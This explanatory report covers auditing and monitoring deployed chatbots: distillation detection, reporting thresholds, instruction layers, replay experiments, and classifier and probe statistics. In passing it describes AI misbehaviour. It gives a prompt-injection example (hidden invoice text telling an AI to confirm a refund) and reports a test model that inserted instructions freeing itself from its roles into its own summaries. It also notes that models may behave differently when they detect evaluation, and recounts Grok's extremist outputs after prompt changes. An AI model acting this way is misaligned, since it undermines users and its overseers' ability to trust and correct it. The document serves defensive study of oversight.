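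The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a programmer. Many of the prompts were also harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The pattern became visible when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

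Linking accounts to one another is easier than linking them to a company. Shared payment methods and synchronised requests can show that accounts belong to one network, but the network may have many customers. Anthropic found a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction with unrelated customers' requests, so it would have been wrong to attribute all the traffic to one laboratory. Identifying the laboratory required other evidence, such as the request metadata.

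Anthropic has not published the metadata or the account records, so readers have to trust its attribution. It says that in some cases industry partners saw the same behaviour on their own services. Just Security reports that three US developers disclosed extraction in February 2026. This gives the accusation some support, though all three compete with the companies they accused.

Latent Space noted that none of the accused companies had yet responded, and that the accusations came as Anthropic's chief executive was calling for stricter export controls on China. After later US accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, China's Ministry of Commerce said the claims lacked evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Both sides' motives are a reason to treat their claims with caution, but they don't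 establish who controlled the accounts.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that Anthropic has reason to be concerned but disputes how much the extraction helped. It considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. It estimates that the other two companies obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but doubts that distillation was crucial to their progress. A small effect on the models would not weaken the evidence that the accounts were coordinated.

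### Choosing a response

Once a reviewer has examined an account, she has to decide what to do about it. A simple calculation can help. Let *p* be the probability that the concern is real, *B* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that the response would cause if it isn't. Responding does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when

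*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If wrongly banning a customer is nine times as bad as letting a misuser continue, the insurer should ban a customer only when the probability of misuse is above 90%. If offering a helpline to someone who doesn't need it is a hundredth as bad as failing to offer it to someone who does, a probability of need of about 1% is enough to offer it. These weights are judgments, but writing them down lets other people question them.

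The table gives illustrative thresholds for the insurer.

| Response | Evidence needed | Harm if the insurer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis support: a helpline and an offer to talk to a trained employee | One plausible sign of danger or severe distress | Usually mild annoyance |
| Human review of the account | A pattern such as four mild flags in 20 conversations | Loss of privacy |
| Warning | A breach that might be a misunderstanding | Offence |
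| Restriction, such as no refunds through the assistant | Strong evidence that somebody is misusing that function | Delay for an honest customer |
| Ban from the assistant | A serious or repeated breach, confirmed by a person | Loss of a service |
| Report to the authorities | Good evidence of a crime or a credible danger | Investigation of an innocent person |

Operators don't have to try the mildest of these responses first. A suicidal customer may have broken no rule and needs help at once, without waiting for a warning or a review. If someone threatens to attack a named employee tomorrow, the operator may be justified in calling the police before deciding whether to close his account.

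The responses also require different information about the user. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that its investigators identify who is behind an activity "where the evidence allows", and that the company bans the accounts involved. The company can therefore ban an account without knowing the user's name, but police may be unable to do much with a report that lacks a name or location.

Anthropic detects and reports child sexual abuse material that people upload to its own services, using classifiers and codes calculated from known images. A match with a known image usually needs little interpretation, unlike a sentence about violence or suicide, whose meaning can vary greatly depending on who wrote it and what came before.

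In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The number of flags alone can't show whether a company responded properly. A court or an auditor would also want to know when each flag became available, whether a person or another program received it, and what happened next. If the system offered help, the log should contain the words shown on the screen.

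An insurer's log should record separately whether the assistant detected distress, whether it offered help and whether the customer reached a trained person. Suppose the assistant shows a customer the same helpline number after each of ten increasingly desperate messages. A count of helpline messages would make this look like ten successful responses, although nobody had contacted her. The insurer could require an employee to step in after the second message, or after the first if she mentioned a plan to harm herself.

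### When to tell the police

OpenAI had banned an account later linked to the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but had not alerted the police before the attack. Banning a user doesn't make them less dangerous outside the service. It may also keep the company from noticing that they are getting closer to acting, unless they return and someone links the new account to the old one.

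Companies also have to distinguish threats from other talk about violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes that people may write about violence in fictional, historical, political or personal contexts. The company trains ChatGPT to set limits when a conversation moves towards threats, potential harm to others or real-world planning. It consults psychiatrists and experts on civil liberties and law enforcement.

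The case for reporting sooner is strongest when the possible harm is irreversible. A company may hold the earliest sign of an attack while the police know about a previous assault or a gun in the house, and neither might be alarming alone. If the company waits until its own records are conclusive, the police may never get the chance to combine the two pieces of information. A threshold that requires imminent danger may also exclude a detailed, credible plan for next month.

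One argument against lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police is that it would add many more reports about innocent people than about attackers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of a service's 100 million users reveal plans for an attack. A strict threshold leads to 100 reports, 20 of them about real attackers. A lower threshold leads to 12,000 reports, 60 of them about real attackers. The police would learn about 40 more attackers and 11,860 more innocent people, or about 300 innocent people for each additional attacker. Officers might then overlook an important report among thousands of weak ones.

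The innocent people might include novelists, frightened teenagers and people with violent thoughts they would never act on. A visit from armed police could endanger someone already in crisis. If users expect such visits, some will stop telling anyone what they are thinking, and the company will lose both the warning and the chance to suggest help.

How many mistaken reports are acceptable therefore depends on what the police do with each one. If an officer compares it with existing records and closes it the same day, 300 mistaken reports may be acceptable to find one attacker. If each report leads to a home search, they probably aren't. A company could lower its threshold for human review without lowering its threshold for reporting, so that trained staff see more cases and the police receive only the credible ones. This works only if the staff can also call someone at night.

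A customer who writes "I could kill whoever designed this form" to the insurer probably deserves an apology and a simpler form. If a customer writes "I'll be at your Leeds office on Friday with petrol", an employee should call the police, because the message includes a place, a day and a method. For messages between these extremes, the employee should record why she did or didn't make a report, and which new facts would change her mind. If the same customer asks on Thursday when the Leeds office closes, whoever reads that message needs to see her note.

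## Telling the layers apart in a chat interface

In a chat transcript, it is clear which words are the customer's, but the origin of the assistant's words is often much less clear. Suppose a customer asks whether her refund is sorted, and the assistant replies, "Yes, we've approved your £450 refund," when nobody has approved it. The model may have made this up, copied it from a note about an earlier conversation, followed a badly worded system prompt, or repeated a line from a document. The transcript would look the same in all four cases because it contains only her question and the false answer.

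The company name on a chat window doesn't show which layer caused a strange answer. A user will probably blame "the AI", although the cause may be an old saved note or a line of ordinary code. An insurer that rents its model can at least check what text it sent to the provider and what came back. When one company runs all three layers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, outsiders can't observe that exchange.

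### Text the user doesn't see

*Memory* saves information from earlier conversations and adds it to the model's input later. The application controls what is saved and when it is added, but the content is often the user's own words. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools.

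Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he requests a chocolate fondant in a later conversation, the model should ask whether he wants to make an exception, and order it if he confirms. Someone who read only the later conversation would see an assistant questioning a simple order, and might blame a paternalistic model or an odd system prompt.

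Memory can also affect a reply without leaving any visible sign. In another example, a user who has mentioned her pregnancy in private asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model should refer only to dietary restrictions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post comparing the new Spec with the old one, summarises the guidance as using such information silently or naturally where possible. A model that follows this guidance well makes its use of memory harder to detect from a transcript, so the insurer should log the exact memory text that went into each call, with the date and conversation it came from.

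Some chat products let users write standing instructions for a custom assistant and share it with other people, which makes it harder to tell the user from the application. Suppose the insurer let brokers build assistants for their own clients, and one broker wrote, "Tell clients we've approved their refund, so that they stop phoning." The clients would see the insurer's logo. If the log labelled the instruction "system prompt", an investigator might blame the insurer's staff, and if it labelled it "user", she might blame the client. She needs to know which account each instruction came from.

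The input may also contain text from strangers. In a *prompt injection*, somebody hides an instruction for the model in a web page or document. A garage could add a line in white type to an invoice, telling any AI that reads it to confirm the refund. Under the 2024 Model Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the model should by default treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. Models can still get this wrong, even when the text isn't malicious. If a staff manual contains the line "Tell the customer that we've approved her refund once a manager has signed", the model might tell her without waiting for the signature.

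The model itself sometimes writes the misleading text. During long tasks, a model may summarise its progress so that it can continue with a fresh input. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reports that a model in testing added an unrelated instruction to such a summary, declaring itself free of the roles that bind other chatbots. According to Outlook India's *You Are Freed*, OpenAI found 27 summaries with instructions of this kind and called the behaviour extremely rare. In the case OpenAI described, the model's behaviour did not observably change. But an investigator who found that text in a later input, with no record of which step produced it, could easily have suspected an attacker or a rogue employee.

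Dates don't always help either. On the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it also changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter, less flattering answers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). For Plus and Pro subscribers, the change affected only the model ChatGPT can switch to after they reach a message limit. A subscriber who reached the limit during the day might have noticed a new style in the evening but not in the morning, and blamed the Spec. A record of the model version behind each answer would correct that mistake.

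### Which instruction should win

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority in a "chain of command". *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the order in the December 2025 version as root, system, developer and user. Mowshowitz found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" in the current version, which also has weaker defaults called guidelines.

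| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec alone | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | Neither developers nor users |
| Developer | The deployer, within OpenAI's limits | OpenAI, but not users |
| User | The person using the application, within the deployer's limits | OpenAI and the deployer |
| Guideline | The Model Spec's weakest defaults | Anyone above, even by implication |

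The names are confusing because the insurer's system prompt has developer authority, not system authority. The Spec's principles also have levels. For example, a user can explicitly override a user-level principle but not a root-level one.

A reviewer who doesn't know who gave which instruction can misjudge a reply. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the model to "roast" him. The model should generally do so, even though there is a lower-ranking policy against abuse. If he made the request in an earlier conversation and the model remembered it, the current transcript would contain the insult but not the request.

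The order describes what a model should do when instructions conflict, so it can't establish which instruction produced a particular reply. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reports OpenAI's statement that its models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. The order is more useful for deciding who has to fix a problem once the cause is known. If the false approval came from a badly worded system prompt, the insurer should rewrite the prompt. If it came from the garage's invoice, the model obeyed text that had no authority and the insurer's application failed to screen the document, so the model's developer and the insurer would both have something to fix.

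### The components that audits miss

Neumann and Singh (2025) argue in *Caught in the Cascade* that auditors concentrate on the model and the finished application. Memory, system prompts, document collections and safety filters lie between the two, and each can change what the next component receives. Researchers usually test these components one at a time, so they miss effects that arise only in combination.

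*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls the accumulation of these effects a cascade. In a *component cascade*, the effects of connected components add up, cancel out or change one another. In a *stakeholder cascade*, different people and companies control the components, and each usually sees only its own part. Publishing the model's weights doesn't solve this, because the software around the model can remain closed.

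The paper also identifies features of these systems that make audits harder. Components may run only under certain conditions, so two requests to the same application can take different routes. Agents add to this variation by choosing their tools as they work. Some components also blend together, so when something goes wrong it may be impossible to isolate the one responsible, or the combination itself may be at fault. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison from earlier research and liken these components to the ingredients of a soup, which are harder to separate than those of a salad.

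Both papers describe a hypothetical mental-health chatbot whose user writes that he feels overwhelmed. In the 2025 version, the memory retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Under the therapeutic guidelines, the mention of work activates a workplace counselling protocol, and a safety filter combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. In the 2026 version, a separate AI service classifies him as in crisis, an open-weight model writes the response, and somebody files a formal report.

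Testing the model alone would show that it can recognise distress, which isn't the problem here. Testing the application from a new account would probably miss the escalation, because the memory would be empty. But a tester whose account contained three weeks of messages about deadlines could find it. The 2025 paper's claim that neither kind of audit can detect such changes is therefore too strong. The example supports the 2026 paper's more careful claim that application audits may detect some of these effects but often can't identify the cause. The tester would know that a passing remark had led to a formal report, but not whether to change the memory, the crisis detector or the plan for handling a crisis.

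It is also unclear whether anything went wrong. Neumann and Singh acknowledge in the earlier paper that such an escalation may be appropriate, and a good counsellor might have connected the remark with the late nights.

Neither paper includes measurements. Neumann and Singh did not build the chatbot, and they don't estimate how often combined effects cause violations or how many of those violations existing audits miss. Their argument is a good reason to record the components between the user and the model, but the insurer can't tell from it how many problems those records would explain. Someone with a real version of the chatbot could start to find out by sending the same sentence 200 times with the memory and 200 times without it, and counting the escalations in each set.

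### Replaying the conversation

The insurer can use the same method to investigate the false approval.

1. Find the first model call whose output contains the false statement. Later calls include that output in their history, so the model may simply be repeating itself.
2. Recover the exact input of that call from the trace, including any memory text, along with its settings and model version.
3. Write a yes-or-no test for the violation, such as "The reply states that the insurer has approved the refund." The person or program applying it shouldn't know which version of the system produced each reply.
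4. Replace the tools with copies that return the recorded results. A replay connected to the real refund tool could pay the customer 200 times.
5. Send the full input many times, since replies vary, and count the violations.
6. Change one component, keep everything else the same, and repeat. Use the saved passages instead of running a new search, and alternate between versions so that a temporary server fault affects them all.
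7. Compare the rates, and confirm the suspected cause with a fresh set of replays.

The model might behave differently if it recognises a test. The current Model Spec partly addresses this with a root-level rule. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task shows signs of being an evaluation. The model may not follow that rule, so the replay should avoid obvious signs of a test, such as a policyholder called "Test Customer".

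Suppose the insurer runs 200 replays of each version and gets these illustrative results. The differences are from the full system, in percentage points.

| Version | False approvals | Rate | Standard error | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30 | 15% | 2.5 | | |
| Memory removed | 28 | 14% | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Another model | 26 | 13% | 2.4 | 2 | 3.5 |
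| Previous system prompt | 4 | 2% | 1.0 | 13 | 2.7 |

The *standard error* measures how far a result typically strays from the true rate by chance. For a rate *p* in *n* replays, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For the full system, this gives √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the full system and the previous prompt, that is √(2.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 2.7 points.

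Restoring the previous prompt reduced the rate by 13 points, nearly five times the standard error of that difference. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. The differences for the memory and the model are smaller than their standard errors, so chance could easily explain them. These results suggest that the new system prompt caused the problem and that renting the other model wouldn't solve it.

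The memory could still have some effect, since a rough 95% range for the difference runs from 6 points in one direction to 8 in the other. Reliably measuring a true difference of one point would take about 10,000 replays of each version. The insurer probably doesn't need that precision, because it can already remove most of the problem by restoring the old prompt. It would learn more by replaying the new prompt and removing one changed sentence at a time to find the wording responsible.

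The old prompt also produced four false approvals, so the insurer can't be certain that the new one caused the reply this customer saw. If the new prompt never prevents a false approval, there is about an 87% chance that the change caused hers.

### When components interact or inputs are missing

The new prompt may be harmful only in combination with something the insurer didn't change. Suppose the prompt tells the assistant to use the wording of the insurer's letters, and the document search returned a sample letter announcing an approved refund. Removing the letter might also reduce the rate to 2%. The two drops would add up to 26 points, more than the 15% the insurer is trying to explain, because the prompt and the letter cause the problem only together. The insurer could fix it by changing either the prompt or the search, but if it changed only the search, another document might bring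 the problem back.

The escalation in Neumann and Singh's chatbot could work the same way. If the escalation required both the remembered messages and the filter, removing either one would stop it, so each would look like the whole cause.

Components can also hide each other's effects. Suppose the memory contains a mistaken note that a refund was approved, and an earlier message in the conversation contains the same mistake. Removing only the note might change nothing, because the model could still read the message. If the analyst removed them one at a time, she would wrongly conclude that neither had an effect. The insurer could instead test every combination of the suspected components, with each one either old or new, or present or absent. Four components give 16 versions, and 200 replays of each make 3,200, which is only about 1% of the insurer's daily calls.

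Missing inputs are harder to deal with. If the customer uploaded the garage's invoice but the trace didn't keep its text, every replay would lack the invoice's hidden instruction. The assistant might have given a false approval 90% of the time with that instruction, but the replays could still show rates of 15% with the new prompt and 2% with the old one. The insurer would have found a real fault in its prompt, but the wrong explanation for this customer's answer.

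Even if the replays produce no violations, the system could still be at fault. With no violations in 200 replays, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, and at 50,000 conversations a day even a rate of 0.1% would matter. The live conversation may also have contained something the replays lacked. The insurer could look at similar live conversations, and if violations are much more common there than in the replays, it should search for the missing input before attributing the violations to any component.

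### Grok in May and July 2025

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when answering posts on the social network X. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed the fault, which lasted several hours, and that the statements had no connection to their questions.

xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to a statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's internal policies, as IT-Online reports. Whoever made it got around the existing review process. xAI didn't disclose who that was.

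What users saw fits this explanation. When people ask about unrelated things and get answers about the same subject, the cause is more likely something their conversations share than one person's memory or a single bad document. But those conversations also shared a model and much of the application's code, so no one could tell from the public posts alone whether the prompt or the model had changed.

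Grok wrote that its system prompt contained an instruction to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to include it even in unrelated answers, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The article rightly treats this claim as unreliable, since models can invent information. Grok might have been repeating a real instruction or making up a plausible reason for the behaviour people were asking about.

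Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. The timing made a connection plausible, but xAI could have tested it by asking the same question repeatedly with both the earlier prompt and the changed one.

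xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to strengthen its reviews. It also planned a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for a fault in February, so the May incident was at least the second time that its controls had failed by its own account.

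In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In its apology, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. It said the update was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. According to xAI, the update brought old instructions back into use and made Grok susceptible to extremist views in X users' posts. The company said it found the lines responsible through *ablations*, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. This is essentially the replay procedure, but the apology didn't include the number of replays or the rates.

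By then, outsiders could read some of Grok's instructions. xAI's public repository showed that the company had recently added, then removed, a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI blamed instructions that other code had added to the input, although a reader of the repository could reasonably have suspected the removed line. A published prompt can be accurate and still be only part of what the model receives.

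| xAI's claim | What outsiders could check | What they would need to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed the prompt on 14 May | When Grok's public posts changed | The live prompts before and after, with reliable dates |
| The person got around the review process | Only what xAI had disclosed | The record of the change and its approvals |
| Upstream code caused the July posts | The posts, their timing and the published prompts | The code and the full inputs |
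| The July fault was independent of the model | Whether the quoted instructions affect an available Grok model | Replays on the July model and on other models |

Independence from the model could mean that the model hadn't changed, or that another model would have written the same replies. xAI might have meant only the first, and replaying the same posts with and without the old instructions would help test that. The second may be false, because another model might have refused to write praise for Hitler even with those instructions. If xAI substituted another model and the rate of extremist replies fell sharply, the cause would be a combination of the instructions and Grok's willingness to follow them. Removing the upstream code would stop these replies but leave Grok just as willing to follow similar instructions.

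The July apology quoted several of the instructions, so outsiders could at least add them to a published prompt and send similar posts to Grok through its API. A large change in Grok's replies would support xAI's explanation, but a small one would be harder to interpret, because the available model might be a different version and the test might lack part of the original input. xAI could have allowed a stronger check by publishing both versions of the instructions, a sample of affected inputs and the results of its own replays.

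There may be good reasons to withhold some of this. Neumann and Singh warn that revealing safety-related prompts could help attackers get around them. xAI could instead have let an independent investigator replay the affected inputs on its systems, and published the rates without the prompts.

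## Finding rare violations in large volumes of records

A replay has to start from a reply that somebody knows is bad. Customers report some of these, but the insurer has to find the rest among 50,000 conversations a day. Suppose five of those conversations contain a false promise about a refund. At three minutes each, reading all 50,000 would take 2,500 hours, or a full working day for more than 300 people. The insurer therefore needs an automated check to choose which conversations people read.

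### Why an accurate check gives mostly false flags

Suppose the check flags 90% of the conversations that contain a false promise and 0.5% of those that do not. Its *sensitivity*, which many papers call recall, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of conversations without a false promise that it does not flag, is 99.5%.

| | Conversations a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a false promise | 5 | 4.5 |
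| Without one | 49,995 | about 250 |

The *precision* of the check is the share of flagged conversations that contain a real violation. Here it is 4.5 / 254.5, or about 1.8%, so a reviewer would open about 57 flagged conversations for each one that contains a violation.

For a violation that occurs at rate *r*, a check with sensitivity *s* that wrongly flags a share *f* of innocent conversations has a precision of

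*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When *r* is tiny, most flagged conversations are innocent. If 500 conversations a day contained false promises instead of five, the same check would have a precision of about 65%. Perfect sensitivity would raise the insurer's precision only from 1.8% to 2%, but wrongly flagging just 0.05% of innocent conversations would raise it to about 15%.

A supplier could truthfully describe this check as 99.5% accurate, because it classifies that share of all conversations correctly. But violations are so rare that a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

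### Adding a second check

The insurer could run a second, slower check on the 255 flagged conversations. Suppose it catches 90% of the real violations among them and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent conversations. About 4 real violations and 5 false flags would remain, which a reviewer could read quickly. Precision would be about 45%. But the insurer would miss about one violation a day instead of one every two days, because the two checks together catch only 81%.

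This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, but when one check wrongly flags an innocent conversation, the other is often more likely to flag it too. For example, if a customer quotes her travel agent's promise of a full refund, both checks might attribute the promise to the assistant. If the second check also flags 40% of the innocent conversations that the first one flagged, about 100 false flags would remain and precision would fall to about 4%. The insurer should therefore measure the second check's error rate on conversations that the first has flagged, since its error rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower.

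If the two checks are correlated, the second discards fewer of the real violations that the first one caught. But in this example that would keep at most half a violation more a day, which hardly makes up for 95 more false flags.

Checks that use different evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes. The insurer's first check could read the reply, and its second could compare any promise with the policy wording in force. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using a probe, which reads a model's internal activations, and separate classifiers, which read the text. On attempts to misuse the model, the probe's scores were less similar to a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were to each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attempts than combining the two classifiers.

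### What random samples add

A check for false promises won't reveal that the assistant has started insulting people. The insurer also has to read some conversations chosen at random, both to find problems nobody anticipated and to learn what its checks miss.

If a violation occurs at rate *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* random conversations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If reviewers find no violations in 3,000 conversations, the insurer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. There could still be up to about 50 violations a day, ten times the number in the example. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation of a kind that occurs once in 10,000.

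Finding rare violations by reading random conversations takes a lot of time, but the method works well for common violations that the checks miss. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a problem that affects 1% of conversations, and takes about 15 hours to read.

The insurer can use its reviewers' time better by sampling some groups more heavily than others. For example, reviewers could read all 255 flagged conversations, 500 of the 1,000 that came closest to being flagged, and 500 of the remaining 48,745. To estimate the total number of violations, the insurer would count each one found in the second group twice and each one found in the third about 97 times. Finding just one violation in the third group would therefore add about 97 to the estimate, so the insurer should report the uncertainty along with the total.

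### Correcting a measured rate

Suppose the check flags 0.6% of conversations for another violation, again with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. It would be wrong to report that 0.6% of conversations contain the violation, because the check would flag about 0.5% even if none did. The corrected rate is

(flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.006 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) ≈ 0.0011,

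or about 0.11%. That is roughly 56 conversations a day, although the check flagged 300.

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 99.4% instead of 99.5%, the corrected rate would be zero, and if it were 99.6%, the corrected rate would be 0.22%. To know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the insurer would need people to label about 20,000 innocent conversations. With fewer labels, the insurer should report the corrected rate as a range.

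Another way to estimate the true number of violations is to multiply the number of flags by the classifier's precision and divide by its sensitivity. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) studied security rules that people write for a coding agent. A classifier estimated that built-in controls covered 16.6% of the rules, well above what human labels supported. Two people labelled 180 items, 60 from each of the classifier's three groups, and the study weighted the results by group size. For one of the classifier's decisions, sensitivity was 100% but precision was only 35%, so an uncorrected count of those positives would have been almost three times the true number.

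### Rules, classifiers, judges and people

A *rule* here is a fixed test, such as a word list or a limit on an amount. A *trained classifier* learns from labelled examples. A *language-model judge* receives a conversation and a written description of the violation, and returns a verdict.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Almost nothing | Almost none | Missing other wordings; flagging quoted or pasted text |
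| Trained classifier | Cheap to run, but needs labelled examples | Usually a fraction of a second | Poor results on text unlike its training examples |
| Language-model judge | At least one extra model call | Seconds | Verdicts that change with the wording of the question or between runs |
| Human review | Minutes of paid time per conversation | Hours or days | Fatigue, inconsistency and disagreement |

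Rules work best for facts that software can compare exactly. A rule that finds payments above £200 without an approval will make almost no mistakes if the records are complete. It is harder to write rules that judge wording. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to find insults, threats and other abuse in users' messages, with a safeguard for long messages, which often contained pasted books, fiction or code. The safeguard removed 21% to 25% of the flags for sexual content, profanity, insults and threats. An insurer's word lists could similarly flag customers who paste in angry letters from their landlords.

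A judge is convenient for a new rule because the insurer can write a description and have verdicts within hours. Once people have checked enough of those verdicts, the insurer can use them to train a cheaper classifier. The insurer still needs human reviewers to measure how often the judge and the classifier are wrong. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

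### Results from live and realistic traffic

Anthropic's later classifiers combine several of these methods to find requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As with Claude Opus 5, a probe screens the traffic for a second model, here a classifier made from the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted combination of the probe's score and the classifier's. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a *shadow deployment*, in which it scored live requests without acting on the results.

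The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the new system needed 3.5% as much computing as their previous generation of classifiers.

For the insurer, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean 25 flags a day, few enough for one person to read. The paper doesn't report how many of the flags were correct, so their precision is unknown. But even if every flag was wrong, only about one in 2,000 requests was falsely flagged, which is very good for a check that runs on every request. The insurer shouldn't expect the same result for false promises about refunds, because they look much more like its ordinary conversations than questions about nerve agents do.

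Google DeepMind has had similar success detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes performed about as well as a language-model judge at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two, letting the probe decide alone when its score was very high or very low and sending the rest to the judge. Using the judge for 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

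Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long inputs. If a probe averages its scores over a 50-page document, one dangerous paragraph barely affects the result. Kramár and colleagues got better results from designs that use the highest scores in the text instead. Multi-turn conversations and deliberate attempts to evade the probe remained partly unsolved problems. Google has nevertheless deployed probes informed by this work with Gemini.

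An insurer that rents a model can't use either company's probes, but it can build a similar sequence from the text alone. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues did this at Microsoft in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026). They looked for eight behaviours that might harm users psychologically over time, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the model as a substitute for human relationships. They trained classifiers on responses from 47,062 synthetic conversations, and compared the classifiers with a judge on responses that a person had labelled.

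| Detector | Precision | Sensitivity | Judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 76% | 74% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 80% | 71% | 100% |
| Language-model judge | 80% | 78% | None |
| Simple classifier, then judge | 86% | 76% | 73% |

The sequence had the best precision and lost little sensitivity. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, it avoided 97% of the judge calls because fewer of the responses looked suspicious.

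The 86% figure would probably be much lower in live use, because the test deliberately included many examples of the eight behaviours. Only one person labelled those examples. The classifier was also trained on labels from the same kind of judge that later checked its output, so the two probably share some mistakes.

The most useful evidence for the insurer comes from *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot called Ash. The study examined 20,000 randomly selected conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, to find out whether users who mentioned suicide or self-harm received details of crisis services. A language-model judge read each conversation four times. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations in which the judge raised a concern that Ash's own safety classifier had missed.

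The clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the chatbot had given details of crisis services anyway. The other three involved self-harm, and the study counted them as failures.

Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Six concerned suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot had given crisis details in all six. By the rule of three, a sample of this size with no failures means that failures could still have affected up to 0.5% of conversations, or 100 of the 20,000. The flags led reviewers to three failures that the sample would probably have missed.

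The judge flagged all six relevant conversations in the sample and five others, giving it a precision of 55% and a specificity of 99.2%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be about 1.2% for a violation that occurred once in 10,000 conversations instead of once in 100. Its sensitivity of 100% is uncertain because it is based on only six cases, and the true figure could be as low as 54%. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so an independent replication would be valuable.

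### One message or the whole conversation

The Ash study also shows why checking a single message may not be enough. One user explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier didn't flag the messages, though anyone who had read the explanation would have understood them.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had a related weakness because they judged the user's request and the model's answer separately. If a request defines harmless names for dangerous substances, an answer that uses those names can't be understood without it. Anthropic therefore replaced the earlier classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 against its replacement.

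That is roughly half the old rate, but the counts are small. At the old rate, testers would find about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on average, and they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The two systems also protected different models. The reason for reading both sides together is convincing, but these counts are only weak evidence of how much it helps.

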